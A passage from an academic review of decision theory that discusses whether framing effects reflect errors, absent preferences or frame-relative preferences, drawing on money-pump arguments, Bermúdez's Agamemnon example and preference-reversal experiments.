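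Different wordings could bring different sides of such a conflict to mind, and Bermúdez argues that a rational person needs to be able to see the problem from both sides. But it is less clear here than with imprecise values that neither choice would be a mistake. Sher and McKenzie concede that decision theory offers little guidance on which ways of reconciling conflicting values are rational. If a good account of this favoured one of the options, someone who let the wording decide could have chosen the worse one.

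A third kind of hesitation looks similar but isn't an absent preference. Suppose someone wants the cheaper of two mortgages and can't work out which it is. Her values and the loan terms already determine the answer, so if the wording leads her to the more expensive mortgage, she has made a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues call this epistemic incompleteness. She could resolve it with a calculator, which wouldn't help Sartre's student. The small-improvement test can't distinguish her hesitation from an absent preference, because taking a dollar off one of the loans probably wouldn't make up her mind either. The test shows that she hasn't reached a judgement, but not whether there is a right one to reach.

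Mandler (2025), in *Economics without Preferences*, likewise holds that people can lack preferences even when the decision is simple and they have all the information. The disease problem nearly fits this description, since the questionnaire gives every number and the arithmetic is easy. A student who can't rank the programmes probably isn't struggling with the arithmetic, though she may not have thought through what her values imply.

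### Whether gaps can cost people money

The best-known defence of completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose someone has no preference between the egg and the album, and adding a dollar or two to either doesn't change that. She owns the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album for both, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer what she has. He then offers her the egg for the album, and she accepts again. She now has the egg without the dollar, although she knew from the start what both offers would be. Someone exactly indifferent between the egg and the album would have refused the first trade, because she would have preferred the egg and the dollar to the album.

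Gustafsson discusses a version of this scheme that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. He argues that it doesn't matter that few people meet such traders, because whether a person is rational can't depend on which situations she happens to face. But he agrees that the scheme is weak as it stands. She isn't obliged to accept the second offer, and if she refuses, the trader has only swapped an album for an egg and a dollar.

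Framing removes some of that uncertainty. Imagine an official who has a programme that will save 201 of the 600 people for certain. An adviser describes the options in terms of deaths, and the official exchanges the programme for the gamble. Before the gamble is run, the adviser switches to describing lives saved and offers a programme that will save 200 for certain, and the official accepts. One more person will die than under the original programme, and nobody has gained anything. If wording reliably sways choices between unranked options, whoever controls the wording can predict both exchanges.

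Thornley's answer is never to take an option worse than one already turned down. The owner of the egg may still exchange it and the dollar for the album, but she must then refuse the egg on its own. The official may take the gamble but must not then take the programme that saves 200. Thornley was replying to the claim that advanced AI systems must develop complete preferences to avoid such losses, but the rule would protect a person equally well.

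He also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down A to reach a later choice between B and C. She would do this only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. Now suppose the rule forbids B because it is worse than A, and taking C would go against her preferences because C is worse than B. By transitivity, C is then worse than A too, so she would not have turned A down in the first place.

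The rule allows some changes of mind. If the sure programme and the gamble are unranked for a student, and she chooses the sure programme under "saved" and the gamble under "die", she has never taken anything worse than an option she refused. She can protect herself from exploitation and still break description invariance.

### Whether refused options should matter

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because he thinks a choice should depend only on the options still open. Once the owner of the egg has exchanged it and the dollar for the album, he regards the loss of that pair as a sunk cost. If she doesn't prefer the album to the egg, he sees nothing irrational in taking the egg now. Her mistake was the first exchange, which could have led to something worse than she had but not to anything she preferred.

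A person could avoid the simple scheme by being cautious in this way from the start, so Gustafsson constructs one that exploits her caution. His version uses letters, but it also works with the egg and the album. She starts with the egg and $2, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

1. She can pay $1 and keep the egg and the other $1.
2. If she refuses, she can pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. If she refuses again, she can exchange the egg and the $2 for the album and $1.
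4. If she refuses that too, she can exchange them for the album alone, or keep them.

She works backwards from the last offer, which she might accept or refuse, since the album and the egg with $2 are unranked. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album alone, which is worse than the album and $1 she would get by accepting, and could not lead to anything she prefers, so she would accept. At the second offer, she would in effect be choosing between the egg alone and the album with $1, which are also unranked, so she might do either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg alone, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the egg and $1 she would get by accepting. If she is cautious, she will pay the dollar, although she could have refused every offer and kept everything.

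Thornley's rule would protect her here too. If she refused the album with $1, she could not then take the album alone, so she would keep the egg and $2. She also could not take the egg alone at the second offer after refusing the egg with $1. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with either the egg and $2 or the album and $1. Neither is worse than what she would have if she accepted, so she has no reason to pay.

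The disagreement is therefore about whether a person's choice may depend on options she has already refused. The case for ignoring those options is strong when a past loss can't be recovered and she has a preference about what to do next. It is weaker when she has no such preference, because following a rule that counts them then requires no sacrifice she can identify at the time, and it spares her a result she would have rejected at the beginning.

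Even if Gustafsson is right, his argument doesn't restore the error reading. It would show that a rational person has no gaps in her preferences, but not that the student has a complete ranking that one of her answers contradicts. Her fault would be failing to form a preference, and no one could correct that by working out which answer was mistaken.

Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way when comparing them. People can therefore have a preference between two options without having already formed an opinion about them, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored the sum. But if a student's comparison comes out differently under each wording, it is hard to say which single ranking she is disposed to reach.

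### The price of avoiding exploitation

The rule requires people to remember what they have refused, and computer simulations by Sher and colleagues suggest that this could matter. The simulations compared pairs of traders who had the same incomplete preferences and received the same 50 offers but used different policies when their preferences didn't settle a trade. The policies were to choose at random, to keep what one had, or to treat past choices as precedents, which is a form of what psychologists call coherent arbitrariness. Traders who chose at random often ended up with definitely worse goods than traders who used either of the other policies.

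With perfect memory, following precedents was the best policy by a very small margin. In 0.34% of cases it led to a definitely better result than keeping what one had, and it never led to a worse one. But when each precedent had a 1% chance of being forgotten in every round, keeping what one had sometimes did better, and when the chance was 10%, the advantage of keeping what one had was much larger. Treating choices as precedents isn't quite the same as Thornley's rule, but both fail when people forget.

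Keeping what one has needs no memory, and Mandler recommends it as a general protection. A person who trades only for something clearly better can never end up with a worse version of what she started with. Mandler argues that much of what behavioural economists treat as irrational attachment to the status quo is this sensible precaution. The drawback is that what she ends up with depends heavily on what she starts with, since she would keep either the egg or the album if she happened to have it. The precaution also gives no guidance when there is no status quo. Neither programme in the disease problem is described as already in place, so a cautious student still has to choose, and the wording can still influence her choice.

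Another possible drawback is that someone who follows Thornley's rule may behave as if her preferences were complete. In the discussion of Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic argues that an AI agent using a rule of this kind would pick a plan at the outset and then act as if it had a complete ranking that fitted the plan. Petersen replies that one run of choices doesn't reveal such a ranking. Offered the egg, the egg with a dollar or the album, a person with gaps in her preferences might take the album today and the egg with a dollar tomorrow. If her preferences were complete, these choices would suggest that she was indifferent between those two, and so preferred the album to the egg alone, which she doesn't.

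*Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can commit itself to a more complete set and do strictly better even by its original preferences. Petersen doubts this, because his results rule out any other sequence of actions that would predictably leave the agent better off by its own preferences. This unsettled dispute is about whether filling the gaps would benefit the agent. A person who filled them for that reason would be adopting new preferences, and her earlier frame-dependent answers would not have been mistakes about those preferences.

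### Telling absence from error

None of this shows that the students in the disease problem lacked a preference, because they could have given the same answers if they had a ranking and the wording distorted it.

Making one programme slightly better would not show which of the two explanations is right. In the square-root version of prospect theory applied earlier to the disease problem, a person takes the sure programme under "saved" if it saves more than about 67 people, but under "die" only if it saves more than about 333. Between those numbers, her choice would change with the wording. If she cared only about the average number saved, one of her two choices would be a mistake everywhere in that range except at 200, where the averages are equal. An observer who saw only that she kept switching after small improvements could mistake her for someone with no preference.

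Evidence that a preference is absent therefore has to come from something other than the switching. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) showed that an observer may be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness using a person's choices alone. They relaxed one of the standard conditions on consistent choice and built a theory in which a person can be indifferent between some options and undecided about others. This departed from the common belief among economists that preferences revealed by choice must be complete. Eliaz and Ok suggest that their theory may also explain the reversals between choosing and pricing that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets.

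*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, reports two experiments with real goods in which some participants had to pick an item every time and others could pay a small cost to put off the choice. The second group's choices were generally more consistent, and a model with incomplete preferences explained that group's behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice. Some of the inconsistency in ordinary experiments may therefore come from making people choose when they have no preference.

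Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, also let people select several options at once, so they could report a tie. Nearly 60% of the participants fitted one of three models in which people have stable preferences that may include ties, gaps or both, so this figure doesn't show how many had gaps. The choices also involved no risk. These experiments make absent preferences a realistic explanation of inconsistent choices in general, but they don't test whether people who switch in the disease problem lack a preference between the programmes. A closer test would give people full descriptions of the programmes, let them decline to choose or say that the two are equal, and check whether those who switch with the wording are the ones who decline.

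## Whether preferences can rationally differ by description

Bermúdez (2026), in *Self, inner speech, rationality and explanation*, defends the frame-indexed reading for some choices. On his view, a person can have a definite preference under each description and rationally hold both. He first set this out in the book *Frame It Again* (2020) and then in a 2022 article, which drew many published commentaries.

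### Agamemnon's two preferences

The main example is Agamemnon, as Aeschylus tells his story. The Greek fleet is on its way to Troy and has no wind. According to a prophet, the goddess Artemis will let it sail only if Agamemnon, its commander, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez attributes two preferences to him:

- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

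Bermúdez calls a person's preferences quasi-cyclical if she prefers an option to some alternative under one frame but prefers the alternative under another. She must also hold both preferences at once and know that the two frames describe the same option. Agamemnon has such preferences, and he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

The requirement that a person knows two descriptions refer to the same thing rules out ordinary ignorance. Someone who has never learned that the evening star and the morning star are both Venus might want to see one and not care about the other. Defenders of description invariance don't object to that, but they expect her to settle on one attitude when she finds out. Bermúdez thinks a person can know the facts and reasonably keep both preferences.

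Bermúdez also distinguishes quasi-cyclical preferences from ordinary cycles, which he agrees are irrational because whatever a person chooses, she prefers something else. He holds that people prefer outcomes as they frame them. Agamemnon ranks the sacrifice framed as obedience above deserting the fleet, and deserting the fleet above the sacrifice framed as murder, so his ranking doesn't loop back. His preferences would form a cycle if they were simply about acts, because he would then prefer the sacrifice to desertion and desertion to the sacrifice.

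### Why this might be rational

The argument has roughly these steps:

1. People's preferences depend on how they value their options, which in turn depends on what the options remind them of and how they feel about them.
2. Different frames bring out different similarities and feelings, so a person can value one option differently under each.
3. In a complicated situation, each frame may bring out good reasons, and some of these lose their force for anyone who steps outside the frame.
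4. A rational person tries to do justice to all the good reasons, which can mean holding several frames at once.
5. Preferences that result from this process are as rational as the process, even if they are quasi-cyclical.

Bermúdez illustrates the first two steps with genetically modified crops. Someone who thinks about how scientists produce them may see them as a new form of selective breeding, and value them as she values traditional farming. If she thinks instead about the contracts that require farmers to buy new seed every year, they may remind her of other ways in which large companies control small ones. Both descriptions are accurate, and each draws attention to something worth caring about.

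Dohrn's *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* quotes a requirement from the 2020 book that, for preferences to differ rationally between frames, a person's frames must not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. Agamemnon's belief in the prophecy meets this requirement because his whole community shares it, which is a generous standard.

The third step is the most doubtful. Dohrn objects that even if some reasons move people only inside a frame, this shows at most that a preference formed outside every frame would leave those reasons out, not that preferences are relative to frames. Leaving them out might be a loss, but a person could still have one preference per pair of options. Bermúdez continues to hold that people can prefer options only as presented to them in some way. But he accepts that in many decisions they choose as if the description made no difference, and he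 bases his argument on hard decisions like Agamemnon's.

### Other things equal

In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau argues that Agamemnon's two preferences hold only other things being equal. A person who says she prefers coffee to tea isn't inconsistent if she orders tea in a café where the coffee is watery and overpriced. Similarly, Agamemnon can prefer deserting a fleet to killing his daughter, other things being equal, and still judge that here, with a goddess involved, he should kill her. Both statements about him are then true, and neither conflicts with description invariance.

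This fits the coffee drinker better than it fits Agamemnon. She is talking about drinks in general, but he is thinking about this girl and this fleet, so it is less obvious what he could be holding equal. He may be thinking about only part of the situation each time. Weisel and Zultan (2022) make a similar objection in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, arguing that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes, and that frames normally influence decisions through ordinary trade-offs.

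Some invented numbers show how this would work, and where it might fail.

| How Agamemnon values each aspect | Obeying Artemis | Killing his daughter | The sacrifice as a whole | Deserting the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same under both frames | +6 | −8 | −2 | −4 |
| When he thinks of obedience | +6 | −3 | +3 | −4 |
| When he thinks of murder | +2 | −8 | −6 | −4 |

In the first row, obedience alone scores higher than desertion, and desertion scores higher than the killing alone. These scores give both preferences in the story. But the sacrifice is both an act of obedience and a killing, and its total of −2 is better than desertion's −4, so Agamemnon has a single preference for the sacrifice.

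In the other two rows, he considers both aspects under either frame, but the frame changes how much each matters to him, so his preference between the whole outcomes does reverse. Weisel and Zultan don't exclude such a reversal, because they allow that framing can change how people perceive a particular aspect when the effects of framing can't be separated into parts. The frame-indexed reading requires this kind of case, but it also requires that neither row be a mistake. A father who counts his daughter's death at −3 while thinking about a goddess has arguably lost sight of how much she matters to him.

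### Reasons, desires and preferences

Francesco Guala, whose commentary Dohrn discusses, accepts that people can have conflicting reasons, emotions and desires under different frames. Shakespeare's Macbeth wants to be king, which means murdering Duncan, and also wants to do his duty to Duncan as his host and kinsman. But most decision theorists use "preference" to mean what a person arrives at after taking all such things into account. On Guala's view, the examples show people who haven't yet formed a preference, or who have formed one and still feel drawn to what they decided against.

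Bermúdez answers that some familiar situations can't be described in terms of desires alone. A person who goes to the gym although part of her wants to stay at home has two desires and acts on the stronger one. But a person who stays at home although she would prefer to go to the gym acts against her preference, which is why people call her weak-willed. Observers can therefore learn what someone prefers from what she says as well as from what she does. Bermúdez concludes from Macbeth's speeches that Macbeth kills Duncan as a way of bravely taking the throne, and that he never comes to prefer murdering the king to fulfilling his duty.

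This shows that people can act against a preference, but the person who misses the gym has only one preference and fails to act on it. To support quasi-cyclical preferences, the speeches would have to show two preferences, each formed with everything taken into account, but they seem equally consistent with one preference and a strong contrary desire. Macbeth's remorse is also inconclusive. Bermúdez treats it as a sign that Macbeth still has both preferences after the murder, but Dohrn points out that Macbeth might have changed his preference afterwards, or might regret having to sacrifice a desire.

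According to Dohrn, Bermúdez replied to Guala that "all things considered" has no single meaning in these cases. If a person can't hold some considerations in mind together, she may have more than one ranking, each based on as much as she can consider at once. This is a better answer because it explains why the process might stop at two preferences. How often it applies is a psychological question. It is hard to apply to Agamemnon, who in the play has both considerations in mind within a few lines.

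In another commentary, Sarah Fisher made the related argument that anyone who realises two descriptions fit the same act is already thinking about the act apart from either description. That person can therefore ask whether they prefer the act to the alternative, and rationality commits them to forming a preference that takes everything into account. Bermúdez replied in 2022 that some reasons weaken when a person considers an act apart from its frame, so the neutral view is not more complete. Agamemnon might think of the sacrifice as "the act that the prophet described" and feel neither horror nor obligation.

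Fisher is surely right that Agamemnon can think of it this way, but the neutral view might give him no preference. He may have no way of weighing a daughter against a fleet, and the prospect of saving one more ship wouldn't help. Insisting that he must form a preference anyway assumes completeness, which defenders of the absence reading reject. Richard Pettigrew similarly suggested that if preferences record which option a person judges better, then neither option is better in these cases, and people report competing reasons under each frame. Agamemnon would then have conflicting values and no preference.

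### Acting on one of two preferences

Preferences are supposed to guide action, and Dohrn doubts that quasi-cyclical ones can. His example is Jean Valjean in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, who is living in disguise when he learns that another man faces punishment for offences Valjean committed long ago. If he gives himself up, he saves the man but abandons a community that depends on him, including a woman and child who may die without his help. He spends a night describing the choice to himself in different ways, and he prefers to serve the community under some descriptions and to take responsibility for his past under others.

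Dohrn agrees that this is a sensible way to deliberate. He even grants, for the sake of argument, that quasi-cyclical preferences could be a rational response to what Valjean finds. But he objects that whichever act Valjean chooses, Valjean knows there is another he prefers under some frame, and this was the reason for calling ordinary cycles irrational. Bermúdez replies that the comparison works only if one ignores the frames. Valjean gives himself up as a way of taking responsibility, and he prefers nothing to giving himself up under that description.

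Something still has to determine which description Valjean acts on. Pettigrew thinks people in this position settle on one ordinary set of preferences before acting, in which case they no longer have quasi-cyclical preferences when they act. Otherwise, Dohrn worries, Valjean's decision depends on which frame happens to be foremost in his mind.

Bermúdez agrees that people act on the frame that is most prominent at the time, but he doesn't think its prominence has to be accidental. In his example of self-control, a person may prefer an immediate pleasure to a greater later benefit, and also prefer resisting temptation to the pleasure, although she knows that resisting temptation and waiting for the later benefit are the same option. If she has worked hard to keep the idea of resisting temptation in view as part of a plan for her life, she isn't acting arbitrarily when she follows it.

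Lau instead holds that the value of overcoming temptation was part of the later benefit all along, so the same person undercounted it at first and then corrected herself. Dohrn also thinks reframing can be a good technique, but that when it succeeds, it replaces the person's old preference with a new one. Both can accept that the temptation persists, because it may persist as a desire.

Another example is a game in which two people sit in a car stuck in snow and each decides whether to dig. If both dig, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one digs, the digger gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither digs, both get nothing. A player who thinks only of herself most prefers to stay in the car while the other digs. When she thinks of the two of them as a team and cares about fairness, she ranks digging together first. Bermúdez considers her preferences quasi-cyclical, since the payoffs don't change.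 Lau thinks the player has simply noticed something about fairness that she had overlooked.

In both examples, a change in ordinary preferences can explain what the person does. The self-control case shows that someone can have good reasons for attending to one frame rather than another. However, those reasons seem to count in favour of the act itself, and Dohrn concludes that the competing preference no longer has a rational role. The students in the disease problem had no such reasons, because a random draw decided which wording they read and therefore whether "saved" or "die" was prominent. They also do not meet the definition of quasi-cyclical preferences, because each saw only one version and did not knowingly value one programme in two ways.

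### Making the frame part of the outcome

A second proposal from Lau keeps description invariance and still lets frames matter. Some projects succeed only if people approach them with the right outlook. For example, there is evidence that students do better if they believe intelligence can grow. It might then be rational for a student to take on a difficult project with this outlook but not without it. Lau suggests that the student is choosing between packages, each consisting of the project and a way of thinking about it. She can rank the packages differently without violating description invariance, because they are different options.

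The disagreement is about more than terminology, even though Bermúdez also says that an option under two frames is two objects of choice. The student's two packages lead to different results, while Iphigenia's death is the same however her father describes it.

If theorists may always add the frame to the outcome, they can make any behaviour consistent. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could say that A when the alternative is B is a different option from A when the alternative is C, and likewise for B and C. Her three choices would then involve six different options and form no cycle. The student in the disease problem could say that she was choosing between "the sure programme described as saving lives" and a gamble described in the same way, and that the other version offered her two new options. Description invariance would still be true, but no set of choices could violate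 it.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Climbing frightens Maurice and sightseeing bores him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference, staying at home after refusing a climb is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing a trip to Rome, and his preferences are consistent. If it isn't, the two are the same outcome and his preferences are circular.

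Applying the rule requires judging which reasons are good, so a psychologist can no longer check whether a participant's preferences are consistent without asking what the participant ought to value. But the rule does explain some judgements that otherwise look like exceptions. If a loss hurts less when a person thinks of it as a cost, that difference justifies a preference, so the frame changes the outcome.

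The rule counts against the student's reversal in the disease problem. Under the sure programme, the same 200 people live and the same 400 die in both versions, and a change of wording doesn't make it rational to prefer one of these results to the other. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, argues more hopefully that rational framing effects may extend to many of the classic experiments and that moral reasons may explain the reversals there. Students may well have had such reasons. Perhaps some thought it wrong to gamble with lives they could certainly save, and others thought it fairer to give all 600 people a chance. Either reason can justify a choice of programme, and the wording may have determined which one came to mind. But both reasons apply equally to both versions, so neither justifies choosing differently when the wording changes. A student who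 can't weigh the two reasons against each other fits the absence reading instead.

Agamemnon's case is harder to judge. If only what happens matters, Broome's rule leaves him with one outcome, in which he obeys a goddess and kills his daughter. Both features are present under either description, so he has to weigh them together against the loss of the expedition. But Bermúdez insists that how and why a person acts matter as well as what he does. Killing Iphigenia reluctantly, out of obedience, may be better than killing her in anger, and if so, Broome's rule counts these as two outcomes. Agamemnon could then consistently prefer the first to desertion and desertion to the second. However, these preferences would be consistent because they concern two different acts, so they would not show him ranking one act in two ways.

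### The order in which considerations come up

Gold and List suggest how reasons and wording could together produce a reversal in a person who doesn't have two stable preferences. They model a decision as a sequence of propositions that she accepts or rejects one at a time. The last is the target, such as "I should choose the sure programme", and the earlier ones are background considerations. She starts with a disposition to accept or reject each proposition and follows it unless the propositions she has already accepted settle the matter. In that case she accepts what logically follows from them, even against her initial disposition.

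Suppose a student is disposed to accept both of these principles:

- If some people can be saved for certain, one should not gamble with their lives.
- If there is a chance that nobody will die, one should not accept certain deaths.

The word "saved" makes her think of the first principle. She accepts it, concludes that she should choose the sure programme, and would have to reject the second principle if it came up later. If she reads "die", she thinks of the second principle first and chooses the gamble. In Gold and List's terms, a framing effect requires that the wording change the order in which she considers the propositions, and that this order change her decision. The order can change her decision only if her initial dispositions conflict, as they do here once she applies both principles to the same two programmes.

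Gold and List see this as a failure of rationality because she hasn't worked out what her dispositions jointly imply. She comes to the questionnaire with two principles and forms a preference between the programmes only by considering them in some order. Her failure differs from the one in the error reading because she has no underlying preference that one of her answers gets wrong. To become consistent, she would have to abandon or qualify one of her principles, and the model doesn't determine which.

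The account is less convincing if her considerations are reasons that she can weigh. She can accept both that there is a strong reason to save some people for certain and that there is a strong reason to keep the chance that nobody dies. Agamemnon seems to think this way. He takes up both considerations before he acts, and neither cancels the other, so a model in which the first consideration settles the matter would understate his conflict.

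## What it means to say that preferences and values are constructed

In Gold and List's model, the student has no preference between the programmes until she works through her principles in some order. Psychologists would call the result a constructed preference, and many think people construct most of their preferences about complicated or unfamiliar things. Moral philosophers use the same word for a theory about what makes something right or good. Confusing the two uses makes it seem that experiments on wording could show that values are invented.

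### Three claims that share a word

The philosopher Warren Quinn described two rescues. In the first, a rescuer has time to save either five people drowning in one place or one person drowning in another. In the second, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over and killing a man trapped on the road. If the rescuer stays away, others can free the man later. Most people think the rescuer may save the five in the first case but not in the second.

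Suppose a woman who has never thought about such cases hears about the second rescue and answers that driving on would be wrong. "Constructed" could mean any of these:

- She computed her answer on the spot from stable values. She has long believed that killing is worse than failing to save, and she applied that belief to a new case.
- She assembled her answer from cues, with no stable values behind it. The story made her picture the man on the road, and a story that dwelt on the five would have led her to the opposite answer.
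- People's attitudes are what make driving on wrong. This is roughly constructivism, a position in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what, if anything, makes moral claims true.

People can work out a preference only when asked and still answer consistently, just as a calculator that stores no sums gives the same total every time. McKenzie and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate the claim that people construct their preferences with the claim that they are incoherent.

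An answer that changes with context can still come from stable values. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment on hiring a programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in an unfamiliar (in fact fictitious) language, and the other had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. People who saw only the first candidate offered a higher salary than people who saw only the second, but people who saw both offered the second more. People who saw different candidates also gave different estimates of how many programs was normal. When the researchers passed these estimates to new participants, who each rated a single candidate, the same reversal appeared. The participants may have wanted the same things from a programmer and differed only in what they believed about the field.

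Neither psychological claim implies constructivism. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The number on the wheel influenced their estimates. The participants assembled their answers from a cue, but the true percentage did not depend on the wheel or on what they thought. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can accept that people often reach moral judgements in the same way.

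Constructivism doesn't imply either psychological claim. The attitudes that make killing wrong might be firm ones that people formed in childhood and recall when someone asks. Drawing a conclusion about value from psychology requires a further premise, such as that what is good for a person depends on her preferences. If that is true and she has no preference between two flats, then perhaps neither flat is better for her.

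### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) begins with a joke, used earlier by Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler, about three baseball umpires. One says he calls pitches as he sees them, and another says he calls them as they are. The third says, "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire's view of preferences. Much of that evidence comes from the reversals between choosing and pricing described earlier.

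In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) designed pairs of safer and riskier bets to produce preference reversals. In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 127 of them set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

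Indifference or carelessness alone does not explain the students' answers. They rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the ratings were as high when their prices contradicted their choices as when they agreed. In 42.5% of all answers, students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher, while in 3.1% they chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each person has one ranking and makes random errors, but even the best-fitting version predicted that the two kinds of reversal would be equally common.

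A second experiment, using 49 pairs of bets and buying prices, helps explain the result. The amounts people could lose strongly predicted which bet they chose but not their prices, and the amounts they could win predicted their prices but not their choices. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's account, people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually by too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point.

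The reversals also occurred in a third experiment, where 14 students played for money and answered every question three times. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student who had three times chosen a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600. Yet he priced the first bet at 400 points each time, and the second at 500, 650 and 550. Another student explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing and the prizes when pricing, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem."

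Economists tried hard to eliminate preference reversals. Slovic recounts that in 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections to the finding, including that the experimenters were psychologists and might have made people behave oddly. They added incentives, let participants report indifference and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later worked out what caused these reversals. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, but prices the safer bet at $4 and the riskier bet at $6. She is also asked to choose between each bet and $5. If she takes the $5 over the riskier bet, her price of $6 was too high, judged by her own choices. If she takes the riskier bet over $5, and $5 over the safer bet, her choices form a circle, because she had chosen the safer bet over the riskier one. Only 10% of the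 reversals were circular. The other 90% came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, and most of those came from overpricing the riskier bet. The participants' choices were therefore mostly transitive, which counts against the suggestion that they had no orderly preferences at all.

This could still mean that people have stable preferences and price bets badly. But Slovic warns that "overpricing" only describes a disagreement between two answers and doesn't make the choice the true one. The mistaken answer is even harder to identify in a road safety experiment he reviews. When people chose between two programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants saw the same problem with one figure missing and did a matching task, filling in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Their numbers implied that only 4% of them would have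 chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues suggest that choosing leads people to ask which consideration is more important, while matching makes them work out how much of one they would trade for the other. Someone who has never decided how much public money a life is worth may have no existing trade-off for either method to measure.

Slovic concludes that people don't read their preferences off a "master list". This is well supported, but it rules out only stored answers. People could still either compute their preferences or assemble them when asked. Slovic and two colleagues assumed more when they argued that surveys asking what people would pay to protect the environment should help respondents build a defensible valuation, rather than try to uncover an existing one.

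### Arbitrary prices and orderly differences

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested whether people have a definite value for even a simple product. They showed 55 business students six items, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each item, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then gave the most they would pay. Some of the decisions led to real purchases. Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. More than 95% of the students still valued the keyboard above a trackball from the same range. The students seemed to know which product they preferred without having a definite dollar value for either.

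Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. In their account, a person begins with a range of acceptable prices, and something irrelevant may determine which one she chooses. She then treats that first answer as a precedent. If she has agreed to pay $25 for an ordinary wine, she will pay at least that for a better one. An economist who saw only the later answers could wrongly conclude that her preferences had existed all along.

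The other experiments used an unpleasant noise, so that people could sample what they were valuing. In one, 132 students first considered hearing it again for 10 or 50 cents, or saw no amount, and then named their own price over nine trials. Those who had seen 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had seen 10. All the groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, and the gap between the 10-cent and 50-cent groups did not close with experience.

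In an experiment with longer noises, social security numbers again shifted the prices, but had no detectable effect on where people ranked the noise in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus, so the arbitrary part of the valuation might have been the conversion into money. But answers also shifted without money involved. People would accept 82 seconds of noise to avoid a drink of vinegar and Gatorade when a question mentioned one minute of noise, and 162 seconds when it mentioned three. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) argue in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad for them even after sampling it.

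The evidence that plainly random numbers affect people's valuations is weak. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, decide whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then name their lowest selling price. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their review of 19 studies, including their own, found no effect when the number was clearly random and a sizeable one when people could have taken it as informative. In one earlier study, about a third of participants thought a number based on their social security number was informative.

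*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger review of 2,601 results on many kinds of judgement, also reports a large average effect, but the effect is smaller or absent when the numbers are random or people have incentives. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) found the effect on willingness to pay generally robust, although Ioannidis and colleagues object that the study's instructions didn't rule out a link between the random number and the true price.

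If people take a number as a hint about an item's price, they are acting much like the patient who hears that 85% survive. Their answers then come from a new belief, and don't show that they lacked values. This explanation fits the wine experiment better than the noise experiment, because participants had already heard the noise. Ariely and colleagues also played people three different noises, pairing them with the amounts 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order for some people and in reverse for others. By the third noise both groups had seen all three amounts, but those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 asked for 45. If the amounts were only information, their order shouldn't have mattered. This is better evidence than the social security numbers that people construct their prices, though it comes from only 44 students.

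### Whether experience uncovers a preference

Plott later explained such results differently. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have stable preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them. On this view, people's first answers in an unfamiliar task are partly impulsive or confused, and their later answers are a better guide to their preferences. The hypothesis is a version of the error reading that also explains how people could correct their errors.

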